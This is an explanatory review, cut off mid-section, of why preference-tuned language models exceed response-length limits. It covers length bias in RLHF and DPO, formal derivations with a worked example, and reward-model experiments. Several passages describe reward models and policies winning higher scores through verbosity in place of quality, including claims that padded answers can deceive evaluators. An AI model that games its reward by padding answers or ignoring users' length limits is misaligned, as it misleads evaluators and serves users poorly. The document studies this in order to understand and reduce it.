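# Whether preference-tuned language models follow response-length instructions

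## Length instructions, preference tuning and length bias

A length instruction is a request in a prompt that sets how long the answer should be. For example, a user might ask a chat model for help with neater handwriting and add "Answer in 80 words or less". If the model returns 200 words, it has broken the instruction, even if the advice is sound. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Meta's Llama 3 on prompts with such limits. In the paper's 2024 preprint, that model's answer about handwriting was 70 words long with an 80-word limit and 456 words long with no limit.

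When a model exceeds a length limit, the usual explanation is preference tuning, which trains the model on judgements of which of two answers is better. Longer answers often win those judgements. But the model might also exceed the limit because it was never trained to put length limits ahead of other qualities, or because it can't reliably track how many words it has written. The cause matters because each one requires a different fix.

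### The training stages

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. It can then continue a text but does not reliably answer a request. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of preference tuning, describes the steps that usually follow.

In supervised fine-tuning, which comes first, developers collect prompts with good answers and adjust the model to make those answers more probable. The model sees only answers to imitate, so it is never shown that an overlong answer is a mistake. Yuan and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning is not enough to teach a model to follow length instructions.

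Next, developers collect preference pairs. A person, or another model acting as judge, reads two answers to the same prompt and marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. The pair usually doesn't include the reason for the choice. If the chosen answer was more accurate, friendlier and 90 words longer, the pair does not show which of these differences led to the choice.

The developers then fit a reward model to the pairs. This model gives a prompt and an answer a single score meant to predict human preference. In the common design, which Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, the reward model is the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that turns the whole text into one number. Training pushes the chosen answer's score above the rejected one's, and only the gap between the two matters. The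 same score has to reflect accuracy, tone and obedience to a word limit.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty keeps the language model close to its fine-tuned starting point, because if it drifts too far, it can get high scores for answers that people would not like.

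Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It makes each chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. Standard DPO uses a fixed set of pairs, whereas RLHF scores new answers during training. Both methods rely on the same kind of judgement, so either can pass the judges' habits on to the model.

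Preference tuning treats a length instruction like any other part of the prompt, so it teaches a model to follow the instruction only if answers that do so win the comparisons. Released preference data seem to contain few length instructions, according to the 2024 preprint. Most developers do not publish their data, so outsiders cannot tell how far this holds for commercial models.

### Length bias and default length

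Length bias is the tendency of a judge, reward model or trained model to favour longer answers more than their content justifies. It is hard to identify because longer answers often do contain more. In the 3,200 human-ranked pairs that the preprint takes from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations, the chosen answer was longer in 1,894 pairs, shorter in 1,083, and within ten words of the other answer in the remaining 223. Always picking the longer answer would therefore match the human choice in most pairs. This does not show that the people who ranked them were biased. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that readers often rate a thorough explanation above a vague one, and thorough explanations tend to be longer.

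For the same reason, a correlation between length and score cannot establish whether a reward model is biased towards length. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.533 between answer length and reward for a standard reward model, but some of that could reflect useful detail in the longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses a cleaner test, comparing the scores of model-written answers to school mathematics problems, some short and correct, some padded and correct, and some wrong. Padding adds nothing to a correct solution, so any change in score it causes is bias. An older reward model rewarded verbosity, while some newer ones overcorrected and penalised it.

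Default length is the length of a model's answer when the prompt contains no instruction about length. It varies with the question, and often no single value is right. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff, which a few sentences or several pages could satisfy. Preference tuning influences default length. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), a standard reinforcement learning run against a reward model raised the average answer length of Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on a benchmark of hard user questions.

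A model that writes long answers by default can still follow length instructions. Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?*, asked models to comment on photographs from an online forum where human critics averaged 54 words. With a minimal prompt, the large open model Qwen3.5-397B averaged 377 words, about seven times as many. When asked for 50 to 150 words, it averaged 119, and when asked for 30 to 60, it averaged 48. Because these are averages, individual answers may have fallen outside the requested range.

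### Maximums, minimums, exact targets and vague requests

A length instruction can set a maximum ("80 words or less"), a minimum ("at least 400 words") or an exact target ("write a 50-word summary"). A range combines a minimum and a maximum. The term "length limit" refers only to maximums.

A maximum is the easiest of these to satisfy, since any sufficiently short answer obeys it, even a useless one. Under a 20-word limit, the specially trained Llama 3 responded to the handwriting question only by saying that it would be happy to help. Yuan and colleagues therefore report both a violation rate and a win rate. The violation rate is the percentage of answers that exceed the limit. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which the tested model's answer beats a baseline answer, with any answer over the limit counted as a loss.

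*Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (2026) lists minimum lengths among the strategies that fail to keep GPT-5's answers short. This is expected because a minimum sets no upper limit, so a 600-word answer satisfies "at least 40 words".

An answer can miss an exact length target by being too long or too short, and almost every answer misses by a little, so a test needs to give partial credit. *LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with lengths from 16 to 8,192 words, scores an exact hit at 100. An answer 10% too long gets about 82 and one 10% too short about 61, on the reasoning that a reader can delete extra text but cannot supply what is missing. OpenAI's o3-mini, the best of the 26 models tested, averaged 75.4 on exact targets and 99.5 on maximums. Those models date from early 2025 or before, but the gap shows why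 a result for one kind of length instruction does not carry over to another.

Requests such as "be brief" are a separate case because they give no number. No answer can strictly violate them, so one can only check whether the answer is shorter than the default. Cai and colleagues remark that language models respond to words like "concise" and "verbose" but struggle with "150 words or less". OpenAI's GPT-5 models have a similarly loose verbosity setting. Developers choose low, medium or high, and OpenAI warns on its help page that the setting is not a hard limit.

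### Words, tokens and characters

Word counts depend on the counting method. The 12-word reply about handwriting is "Yes, I'd be happy to help you improve your handwriting skills!" A word processor that splits text at spaces finds 11 words. The preprint's counting program finds 12 because it splits "I'd" into two and ignores punctuation. An answer right at its limit can pass under one method and fail under the other, but a 200-word answer exceeds an 80-word limit whichever method is used.

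The same sentence has 62 characters, including spaces. Character limits matter for languages such as Chinese, which does not put spaces between words, so Zhang and colleagues count words in English and characters in Chinese. For English text, the GPT-5 strategies in *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* include a warning that character or sentence limits are less dependable than word limits.

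Language models work in tokens, chunks of text that may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The number of tokens in a given text can vary, and OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide cautions that the way messages are converted into tokens may change from one model to the next.

Developers can also cut an answer off at a set number of tokens. OpenAI's help page shows a request for a summary of about 80 words together with a cap of 120 tokens. The request is an instruction to plan a short summary, while the cap stops the text at token 120, even mid-sentence. OpenAI's older advice, which a user quotes in the forum thread *How can I restrict the number of words in a certain range*, was that the cap does not control the length of the output and that a model should rarely reach it. An answer that the cap cuts off may have a permitted length, but the model has not followed the instruction.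 Ghiasvand and colleagues therefore report compliance with the requested range separately from the cases where the token budget ended the text. A cap cannot enforce a minimum length, and OpenAI offers no setting for a minimum number of tokens.

A length instruction applies to the answer the user sees. Many current models write hidden reasoning first, and developers control its length with a separate setting. A model that reasons for 3,000 tokens and then answers in 75 words has obeyed an 80-word limit. Hidden reasoning matters here only because it can help the model follow the instruction. Zhang and colleagues saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, draft an answer in its reasoning, count the words and revise the draft. This partly helped with short targets but failed with long ones.

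### Three explanations and their predictions

The explanation that follows most directly from length bias is that training has made longer answers more probable in general, and a few words in the prompt do not outweigh that effect.

Another explanation is that the preference pairs rarely contained a length limit, so the model was rarely trained on cases where a good long answer lost to a decent short one because of its length. Such a model writes at its default length or moves only part of the way toward the requested one. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) describes length control as hard even for frontier models when the requested length is far from what the model would write anyway. In its experiment, Gemma, a small open model from Google, never produced an answer of the right length when asked for 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words. The researchers then taught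 it a new word, using preference pairs of answers that did and did not fall within the requested range. With that word in the prompt, many more answers fell within the range.

If poor counting is the cause, the problem is the model's ability. The model may give the limit full weight and still miss it because it does not track how much it has written.

| What to look at | Preference for length | Missing lessons | Poor counting |
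|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the errors | Too long | Towards the default length, from either side | Both ways, and larger for longer targets |
| Minimums | Easy to meet | Missed when the default length is shorter | Missed narrowly, unless the model adds a margin |
| Ordinary preference tuning | More broken limits | Little change | Little change |
| Removing length bias from training | Better obedience | Shorter answers, no better aim | No better aim |
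| Adding preference pairs with limits | Gains only where they outweigh the bias | Large, quick gains | Gains on maximums, few on exact targets |
| The model's report of its own word count | Can be accurate | Can be accurate | Wrong |

Long targets are the best test of the preference explanation. If a model's only fault were a bias towards long answers, it should readily produce 5,000 words when asked. Zhang and colleagues found that at targets of 4,096 words and above, no model consistently scored above 40 out of 100, and answers tended to fall far short. A preference for length cannot explain this. The results are not clean evidence of poor counting either, because at 8,192 words more than a tenth of the answers, on average, stopped early or declined the task.

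The same researchers asked each model to state how many words it had written. In the published examples, models wrote too much when the target was short and underestimated their word count, but wrote too little when the target was long and overestimated it. One small model, GLM-4-9B-Chat, reported the number in the instruction regardless of how much it had written. These results fit well with the explanation that models count poorly. They also partly fit the explanation that models weren't trained to follow length instructions, since both errors bring responses closer to a medium default length.

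Poor counting is a weaker explanation when the instruction sets a maximum. A writer who can't count words exactly can still obey "80 words or less" by stopping at what feels like 50. To produce 200 words through miscounting alone, a model would have to mistake 200 words for 80, a far larger error than a slip of ten or fifteen. The size of an overrun therefore helps identify its cause, but a violation rate doesn't include it. The causes can also combine, since a model that counts roughly and mildly prefers longer responses would err on the long side when unsure, and exceed many limits by a small amount.

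## Theory: how a learned length preference can outweigh an instruction

Preference tuning can make a model break a length limit that it used to obey, even if every step of the training works as designed. This follows from combining two standard formulas. The Bradley-Terry model converts judgements into rewards, and the solution of the RLHF objective converts rewards into answer probabilities.

### From judgements to rewards

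Write x for a prompt, including any length instruction in it, y₁ and y₂ for two answers, and r(x, y) for the reward, or score, of answer y to prompt x. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives the probability that a judge picks y₁ over y₂ as

Pr(y₁ over y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Equal rewards give each answer a 50% chance. If y₁ scores 0.2 higher, its chance is 55%, and if it scores 0.5 higher, 62%. Developers fit a reward model by adjusting r until the formula makes the recorded choices as probable as possible.

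Only the gap between the two answers' rewards matters. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023), which introduced DPO, proves that adding the same amount to both rewards changes neither the predicted judgements nor the best policy under the RLHF objective. Suppose a reward model lowers every answer's score by the same amount when the prompt contains "100 words or less". Its scores depend on the instruction, but the instruction has no effect on training, because the gap between a short answer and a long one stays the same. The instruction affects training only if it changes that gap.

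The fitted gap can also combine real quality with judges' bias. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) prove in *BA-DPO* that we cannot tell from votes whether a feature really makes answers better or all judges overrate it by the same amount, since both lead to the same choices. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that collecting more votes of the same kind does not help.

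### From rewards to a trained model

Researchers call the language model under training the policy, π, and write π(y | x) for the probability that it answers prompt x with y. The reference policy, π₀, is the frozen starting model. RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π₀)

The average is over prompts and the policy's own answers. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. It is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the policy's own answers, with natural logarithms, and it is zero only when the two policies agree. The positive number β controls how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

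This problem has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. So the best policy starts from the reference probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Z(x) cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt:

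odds after training = odds before training × exp(reward gap / β)

A length instruction can change either factor on the right. It changes the odds before training, because the reference policy's probabilities depend on the prompt, and it may or may not change the reward gap.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a user asks for "100 words or less", and only two answers are possible, one of 90 words and one of 250. The reference policy produces the short answer with a probability of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1 in its favor. The reward does not depend on the limit and is higher by D for the long answer. With β = 0.1, the odds of the short answer after training are 9 × exp(−D / 0.1).

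If D = 0.2, the odds are 9 × exp(−2), or about 1.22 to 1, so the short answer's probability falls to 55%. If D = 0.5, the odds are 9 × exp(−5), or about 0.061 to 1, so the probability falls to 6%.

| Reward advantage of the long answer (D) | Comparisons the long answer wins | Probability of the short answer after training | Penalty that makes the odds even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 90% | None needed |
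| 0.1 | 52% | 77% | None needed |
| 0.2 | 55% | 55% | None needed |
| 0.5 | 62% | 6% | 0.28 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.04% | 0.78 |

At D = 0.5, the judges in this example mildly prefer the long answer, choosing it 62% of the time (odds of 1.65 to 1). Dividing by β = 0.1 raises those odds to the tenth power, so training multiplies the long answer's odds by about 148. Ferrara and colleagues derive the same factor for any bias that judges share. When a bias of size c enters the reward, it multiplies the policy's odds by exp(c / β).

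The KL term does not prevent this, because the gain in reward is larger than the KL penalty. In the D = 0.5 case, the long answer's share rises from 10% to 94%, which adds 0.42 to the average reward, while the KL term subtracts only about 0.20. With β = 0.5 instead of 0.1, the short answer would keep a probability of 77%. Lamparth and colleagues note that doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so the scale of the reward matters too.

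The trained policy still responds to the instruction as strongly as the reference policy does. Suppose the reference policy gives the short answer odds of 1 to 3 when the prompt contains no limit. Adding the limit then multiplies those odds by 27. After training with D = 0.5, the short answer has a probability of about 0.2% without the limit and 6% with it, which is still a 27-fold increase in its odds. A model like this can break the limit almost every time because training has made its default answers longer.

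Now let the reward subtract a penalty P from any answer that breaks the limit. The short answer's odds become 9 × exp((P − D) / 0.1). They are even when P = D − 0.1 × log 9, which is D − 0.22. At D = 0.5, a penalty of 0.28 brings the short answer back to 50%, a penalty of 0.5 restores the original 90%, and a penalty of 0.74 gives 99%. In general, with reference odds of O to 1 in favour of the short answer, the long answer becomes the more probable one when

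D − P > β × log O

A model that obeys limits very reliably before tuning can therefore still obey them most of the time after learning a strong preference for length. With reference odds of 999 to 1 and no penalty, the short answer would still have a probability of 87% at D = 0.5.

The penalty P applies only when the prompt sets a length limit and the answer exceeds it. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) instead adds a fixed penalty for every token to the same formula, which pushes towards shorter answers whether or not the user asked for them.

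A real policy spreads its probability over a vast number of answers, and training stops before it reaches the optimum. The formula gives the direction of the change and how it depends on D, P and β, but it does not predict a violation rate.

### DPO's implicit reward

DPO uses the same solution in reverse. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β × log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β × log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model compares two answers. For a preference pair with chosen answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻, the DPO loss is

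−log σ(β × log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − β × log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)))

and training minimises its average over all pairs. The quantity β × log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) is the implicit reward of an answer. It is positive if training has made the answer more probable than it was under the reference policy, and negative if training has made it less probable.

A language model writes one token at a time. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so

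implicit reward = β × sum over tokens of log(π(token) / π₀(token))

A longer answer contributes more terms to the implicit reward. Suppose training has raised the probability of every token in two answers by 1%. With β = 0.1, a 120-token answer has an implicit reward of 0.12 and a 330-token answer 0.33. The difference of 0.21 comes entirely from length. If training had lowered every token's probability by 1%, the longer answer would score 0.21 less than the shorter one.

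### Does DPO itself encourage length?

Lu, Li and colleagues argue in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) that this sum makes DPO favour length even if the judges are unbiased. The extra terms inflate the reward gap when the chosen answer is much longer than the rejected one, and the gap is too small when the chosen answer is shorter. They conclude that DPO learns from long, plausible answers and neglects short, sound ones. The technical report *Limite 1B* (2026) gives a similar reason for replacing the sum with a per-token average.

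*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) claims the opposite, that a loss using the raw sum of token log-probabilities could favour short answers. Every token multiplies an answer's probability by a number no greater than 1, so long answers have low probabilities. This argument leaves out the reference policy in the DPO loss. A long answer is improbable under both the trained policy and the reference policy, and taking the ratio of the two probabilities removes what they have in common. At the start of training the two policies are identical, so every term in the sum is log 1 = 0 and every answer has an implicit reward of zero, whatever its length.

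That starting point also limits Lu and colleagues' argument. The sum magnifies whatever change training has already made, upwards or downwards, but contains no bonus for length itself.

#### What depends on longer chosen answers

The initial push on length comes from the gradient, which is the direction in which a training step moves the model. In the derivation by Rafailov and colleagues, each step raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected answer, with the same weight on both. At the start, this weight is the same for every pair. Training therefore makes long text more likely when the long answer in a pair is chosen and less likely when it is rejected. If long and short answers are chosen equally often, for reasons unrelated to length, the effects that concern only length should roughly cancel.

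Training steadily pushes a model towards longer answers only if longer answers win more often in the data. Raheja and Pochhi state that the gradient encourages verbosity if the chosen answers are systematically longer. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) likewise gives annotators' preference for verbose answers as the likely cause of this push.

Two findings support this view. Ferrara and colleagues added a signature to every answer in a data set and simulated annotators who favoured certain kinds of name. The model used the favoured and unfavoured kinds equally often before training, but after DPO it used the favoured kind with a probability of 0.96. The choice of name barely affects length, so DPO can amplify a shared bias even when the favoured answers are not longer. Lu and colleagues used DPO to train two models on a single data set. The average answer grew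 from 262 to 372 tokens for Tulu 2 13B, but only from 421 to 422 for Llama 3 8B Instruct. If the loss alone made answers longer, both models' answers should have grown, although Llama 3 had already undergone preference tuning, which may have left less room for growth.

#### What could remain with balanced lengths

Even with balanced data, pairs with long answers would affect training differently. A long answer contributes more tokens to the gradient, so it can move the model further. But its implicit reward also changes faster, and a pair's weight in the gradient shrinks as the chosen answer's reward rises above the rejected answer's. Lu and colleagues stress the extra tokens and claim that an inflated reward gap increases a pair's influence, but a larger gap reduces the pair's weight. The extra tokens and the shrinking weight have opposite effects, and the formula alone doesn't show which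 is larger over a whole training run.

In *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) differentiate the loss with respect to the probabilities of the two answers and find that its sensitivity to each is inversely proportional to that answer's probability. Since long answers have much lower probabilities, the loss appears far more sensitive to the longer answer. This difference arises because they differentiate with respect to probabilities. Training adjusts the model's parameters through log-probabilities, and the sensitivities to those are equal in size. Raheja and Pochhi also report a stronger pull on the rejected answer, but they state it for log-probabilities, where the DPO gradient rules it out.

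Liu and colleagues also give an argument that does not depend on this calculation. When a long answer loses, DPO makes it less probable, but the lost probability could go to other long answers instead of the short winner. When a long answer wins, DPO directly makes long text more probable. Together, these effects could leave a net push towards length in balanced data. But DPO also directly makes short winners more probable, and the probability lost by a short loser may go to long answers at least as much as to other short ones. The effects may therefore not cancel, but any net push need not be towards length.

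The implicit reward of the model's own text also tends to rise with length, whatever the policy has learned. Each token that the trained policy samples contributes log(π(token) / π₀(token)) to the sum, and the expected value of that term is a KL divergence, so it is zero or positive. In *LaSeR* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote 32 solutions to one competition mathematics problem, and the log-ratio to its base model rose with the number of tokens in every solution.

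Park and colleagues found that DPO's implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the answers in the preference data. On answers written by the trained policy, however, length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in implicit reward. They attribute the increase in answer length under DPO to this behaviour on answers outside the preference data. But some correlation of this kind would appear for any policy that has moved away from its reference model, so this one is weak evidence that the policy learned a preference for length.

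Standard DPO never scores the model's new answers, so the drift cannot feed back into training. It can if developers use the implicit reward to choose winners for another round. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, the unadjusted implicit reward selected winners that were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losers. The new training data then favour longer answers, even if the original judges did not.

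#### How far the experiments decide it

Lu and colleagues tested their claim on two sets of 27,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a public collection. In one set the chosen answer was always longer, and in the other it was always shorter. Tulu 2 13B averaged 49.7 on five benchmarks before training. Ordinary DPO raised the average to 51.0 with the first set and lowered it to 40.6 with the second. With the second set, the model's score on IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, fell to 6. When the loss used an equal number of tokens from both answers, training on the second set left the average at 49.7.

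Summing over answers of unequal length can therefore do real damage to accuracy. But in each set either the longer answer always wins or the shorter one always does, and the scores don't measure answer length, so these results don't show that DPO makes models verbose when long and short answers win equally often.

The data used by Park and colleagues are closer to balanced. Chosen answers were only about 5% longer than rejected ones in a dialogue collection and 8% longer in a collection of summaries. DPO nonetheless made a small model write answers about twice as long as those in the data. The worked example suggests that this happens because dividing by a small β turns a slight preference into a large change, in RLHF as much as in DPO. This explanation is simpler than supposing that DPO itself adds a bias toward length, and it fits Park and colleagues' finding that smaller values of β gave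 longer answers. The preference for length in the data may also be stronger than the small difference in average length implies, because the average is a poor guide to how often the longer answer is chosen.

These experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, so their effect sizes may not carry over to current systems. The derivations do not depend on the model. They show that DPO can amplify a length preference already in the data, but not whether it creates one from balanced data.

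### The premises of the conflict

Under these formulas, a preference for length is compatible with obeying a length limit. The reward depends on both the prompt and the answer, so it can be higher for a 250-word answer than for a 90-word one when the user sets no limit, and lower when the user asks for at most 100 words. The conflict in the worked example arises only if the reward does not depend on the instruction, so that D is the same with and without the limit and P is zero.

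Ordinary preference data are likely to produce such a reward if a length limit rarely decides the winner. In many pairs with a limit in the prompt, both answers obey it or both break it, so something else decides the comparison and the pair gives no information about P. Pairs in which only one answer obeys are informative, but if judges overlook the limit and choose the longer answer as usual, the reward model learns that the limit doesn't matter.

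Suppose instead that judges take the limit into account. They still choose the 250-word answer 62% of the time when the prompt has no limit, but they choose the 90-word answer 62% of the time when it includes "100 words or less". The fitted reward then favours the short answer by 0.5 whenever the limit is present, which is equivalent to a penalty of P = 1 against D = 0.5. With β = 0.1 and reference odds of 9 to 1, the short answer's odds after training are 9 × exp(5), or about 1,340 to 1, and its probability is 99.9%. The same amplification that made the model ignore the limit in the first example now makes it more likely to follow the limit, and the preference for longer answers to other prompts is unchanged.

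Either premise can also be false while the other is true. A developer could make the reward respond to limits without new preference pairs by counting words with a program and subtracting a penalty when a response breaks the limit. Conversely, a reward model might be trained on many pairs in which the preference depends on a limit and still fail to apply the limit because it cannot estimate length accurately.

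Cai and colleagues found that reward models trained on ordinary pairs of answers did about as well as chance when only one answer obeyed a length instruction, but learned such instructions quickly once the training data contained them. Their method compares one answer under two prompts instead of two answers under one prompt. For instance, an answer that exceeds 100 words should score higher as a reply to the plain request than as a reply to the same request with "100 words or less" added. Since the answer is the same in both cases, any bonus for its length cancels out, leaving only the effect of the limit.

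## Tests of reward models: what they know about length

A reward model will score any answer after any prompt, so researchers can check directly whether it takes length limits into account. They can lengthen an answer, remove the question or add a word limit, and see whether the score changes. The earliest detailed measurements of this kind involved length but no length instructions.

### How much of the reward came from longer answers

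In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues applied RLHF to 7-billion-parameter Llama models, now several generations old, using three sets of preference pairs. In WebGPT, people compared answers to general questions. In Stack, the preferred answer was the one with more upvotes on a technical forum. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, and the one written under a prompt designed to make it worse was always marked as the loser.

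Training lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. Reward rose in all three cases. To find out how much of the rise in reward came from length, the researchers sorted answers from before and after training into bins 20 tokens wide and compared average rewards within each bin. If training had improved the content, a 110-token answer from the trained model should score higher than one of the same length from the starting model. The average gain within bins, weighted by the number of answers in each, estimates how much of the rise did not come from length.

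| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer wins | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model on new pairs | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate over the starting model, ordinary RLHF | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

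On WebGPT, almost the entire gain came from longer answers. The 2% figure is uncertain because the trained model's answers were so much longer that few length bins contained answers from both models. In another run, a stronger KL penalty kept the average answer at 120 tokens. The gain was much smaller, and 15.1% of it was independent of length. Stack's length-independent share may be higher because its answers were already close to the maximum length before training, so there was little to gain by extending them.

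#### A reward based on length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

L is a target length, set at 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. An answer of exactly L tokens scores 1, and one that is 10% too long or too short scores 0.9. Simulated annotators built from OpenAI models compared the resulting answers with the starting model's on 500 prompts per collection. The formula did about as well as the learned reward models, as the last two rows of the table show.

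The formula may have succeeded because the simulated annotators favour long answers, but this explanation is incomplete. In the same paper, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave a win rate of only 48% on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, even though these answers were longer than those of the model trained on the formula. Training on the formula must therefore have changed something besides length. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty was responsible, since it discourages easy ways of adding length, such as repetition. Without the penalty, the win rate dropped to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

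The experiment therefore shows that a rise in win rate was poor evidence that these reward models had learned much beyond length. It does not show that quality depends only on length. None of the prompts tested a word limit, so the results do not show whether a reward model with such a strong length preference would still prefer longer answers when the user asks for a short one.

### Where the preference for length comes from

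Human judges of the WebGPT answers chose the longer one in only 55.7% of pairs, but the reward model trained on their choices gave scores that correlated strongly with length (0.72).

To see how reward models come to rely on length, Singhal and colleagues tracked the gap between the two scores in each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, so the reward model learned little about why people preferred one answer. Where the gap was large, the longer answer usually had the higher score. When the model strongly favored an answer that people had rejected, that answer was usually the longer one. Length is easier to learn than accuracy or relevance, so a model that learns mainly from the easy pairs will rely on length more than the human judges did.

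Removing the imbalance helped in some collections but not in others. The researchers discarded pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each size of length difference. On Stack, the correlation fell from 0.55 to −0.09, and the reward model still picked the right answer 61.9% of the time. On WebGPT, the correlation also disappeared, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.62. Balancing the pairs therefore does not guarantee a reward model whose scores are unrelated to length, perhaps because length is associated with other features of the winning answers.

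The balanced Stack data also help to separate the effect of the reward model from that of RLHF itself. With the balanced reward model, RLHF shortened the average answer from 203 to 148 tokens, and the simulated annotators preferred its answers to those from ordinary RLHF in 57% of comparisons. RLHF also did not lengthen answers when the reward model was trained on judgements of harmlessness. That model's scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, since a brief refusal is often the safest answer. RLHF can thus lengthen or shorten answers, depending on the judgements used to train the reward model.

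#### Are the human judges biased?

These data, like the OpenAssistant rankings, do not show whether the people were biased. *ODIN* (2024) claims that a well-formatted, verbose but less helpful answer can deceive human evaluators as well as language models. Hu et al. (2025), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, found that length influences language-model judges through the amount of information in an answer. Such a judge rewards added facts, which users sometimes want but which can push an answer over a word limit.

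The evidence against reward models is more consistent. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, trace the models' bias to accidental correlations in the training data, such as one between a response's length and its being preferred. Kim, Oh and Lee, in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, likewise describe reward models as scoring verbosity as if it were quality.

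### Scoring answers without the question

In a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, Cai and colleagues asked how much a reward model's choices depend on the prompt. They took the first exchange of each English conversation in OpenAssistant and treated the answer people had ranked highest as chosen and the second-highest as rejected. They set aside 10% of the pairs for testing, then used 30% of the rest for supervised fine-tuning and 70% for training the reward models. The published percentages correspond to 368 test pairs, which would leave only about 2,300 pairs for training the reward models.

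The chosen answer was longer in 59.78% of the test pairs. On average, the trained reward models did no better than a rule that always picks the longer answer.

The researchers then replaced every prompt with the words "empty prompt" in one version of the test. In another, they gave each pair of answers a prompt from a different conversation. A reward model that judges how well an answer responds to a question should do much worse on both.

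| Starting model | Accuracy, real prompt | Accuracy, emptied prompt | Accuracy, swapped prompt | Same choice after emptying | Same choice after swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 63.9% | 64.1% | 64.4% | 89.4% | 87.3% |
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 62.8% | 65.2% | 60.9% | 92.1% | 90.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.1% | 60.1% | 60.3% | 88.3% | 90.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 63.0% | 62.2% | 60.6% | 88.6% | 89.9% |
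| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.3% | 60.1% | 61.4% | 89.4% | 85.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 57.9% | 58.2% | 56.3% | 88.6% | 87.3% |

Averaged over the six models, accuracy was 60.1% with the real prompt and 61.6% with the emptied one. With 368 pairs, each figure is uncertain by about five points in either direction, so the slight improvement is within the margin of error. The important result is that accuracy did not clearly fall. The models also made the same choice with both prompts in over 85% of cases, so the prompt's content affected the choice in at most about one pair in seven.

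This alone does not prove that the reward models picked answers by length, since a reward model, like a person, could often tell a careful answer from a careless one without knowing the question. But Cai and colleagues also sorted the test pairs by the difference in length between the two answers. The reward model built on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct picked the chosen answer 95.5% of the time when it was at least 100 words longer, and 9.1% of the time when it was at least 100 words shorter. For the model built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the figures were 88.1% and 18.2%. Few pairs, perhaps 33, had a much shorter chosen answer, but the contrast is far too large to be due to chance.

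The researchers also tested versions of the chosen answers written at three lengths with roughly the same content. The ordinary reward models' scores rose from the shortest version to the longest.

### Adding a limit to the prompt

Cai and colleagues then tested whether reward models respond to a length instruction. Both answers in each pair met the request, but only one followed the instruction.

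They built these pairs in three steps:

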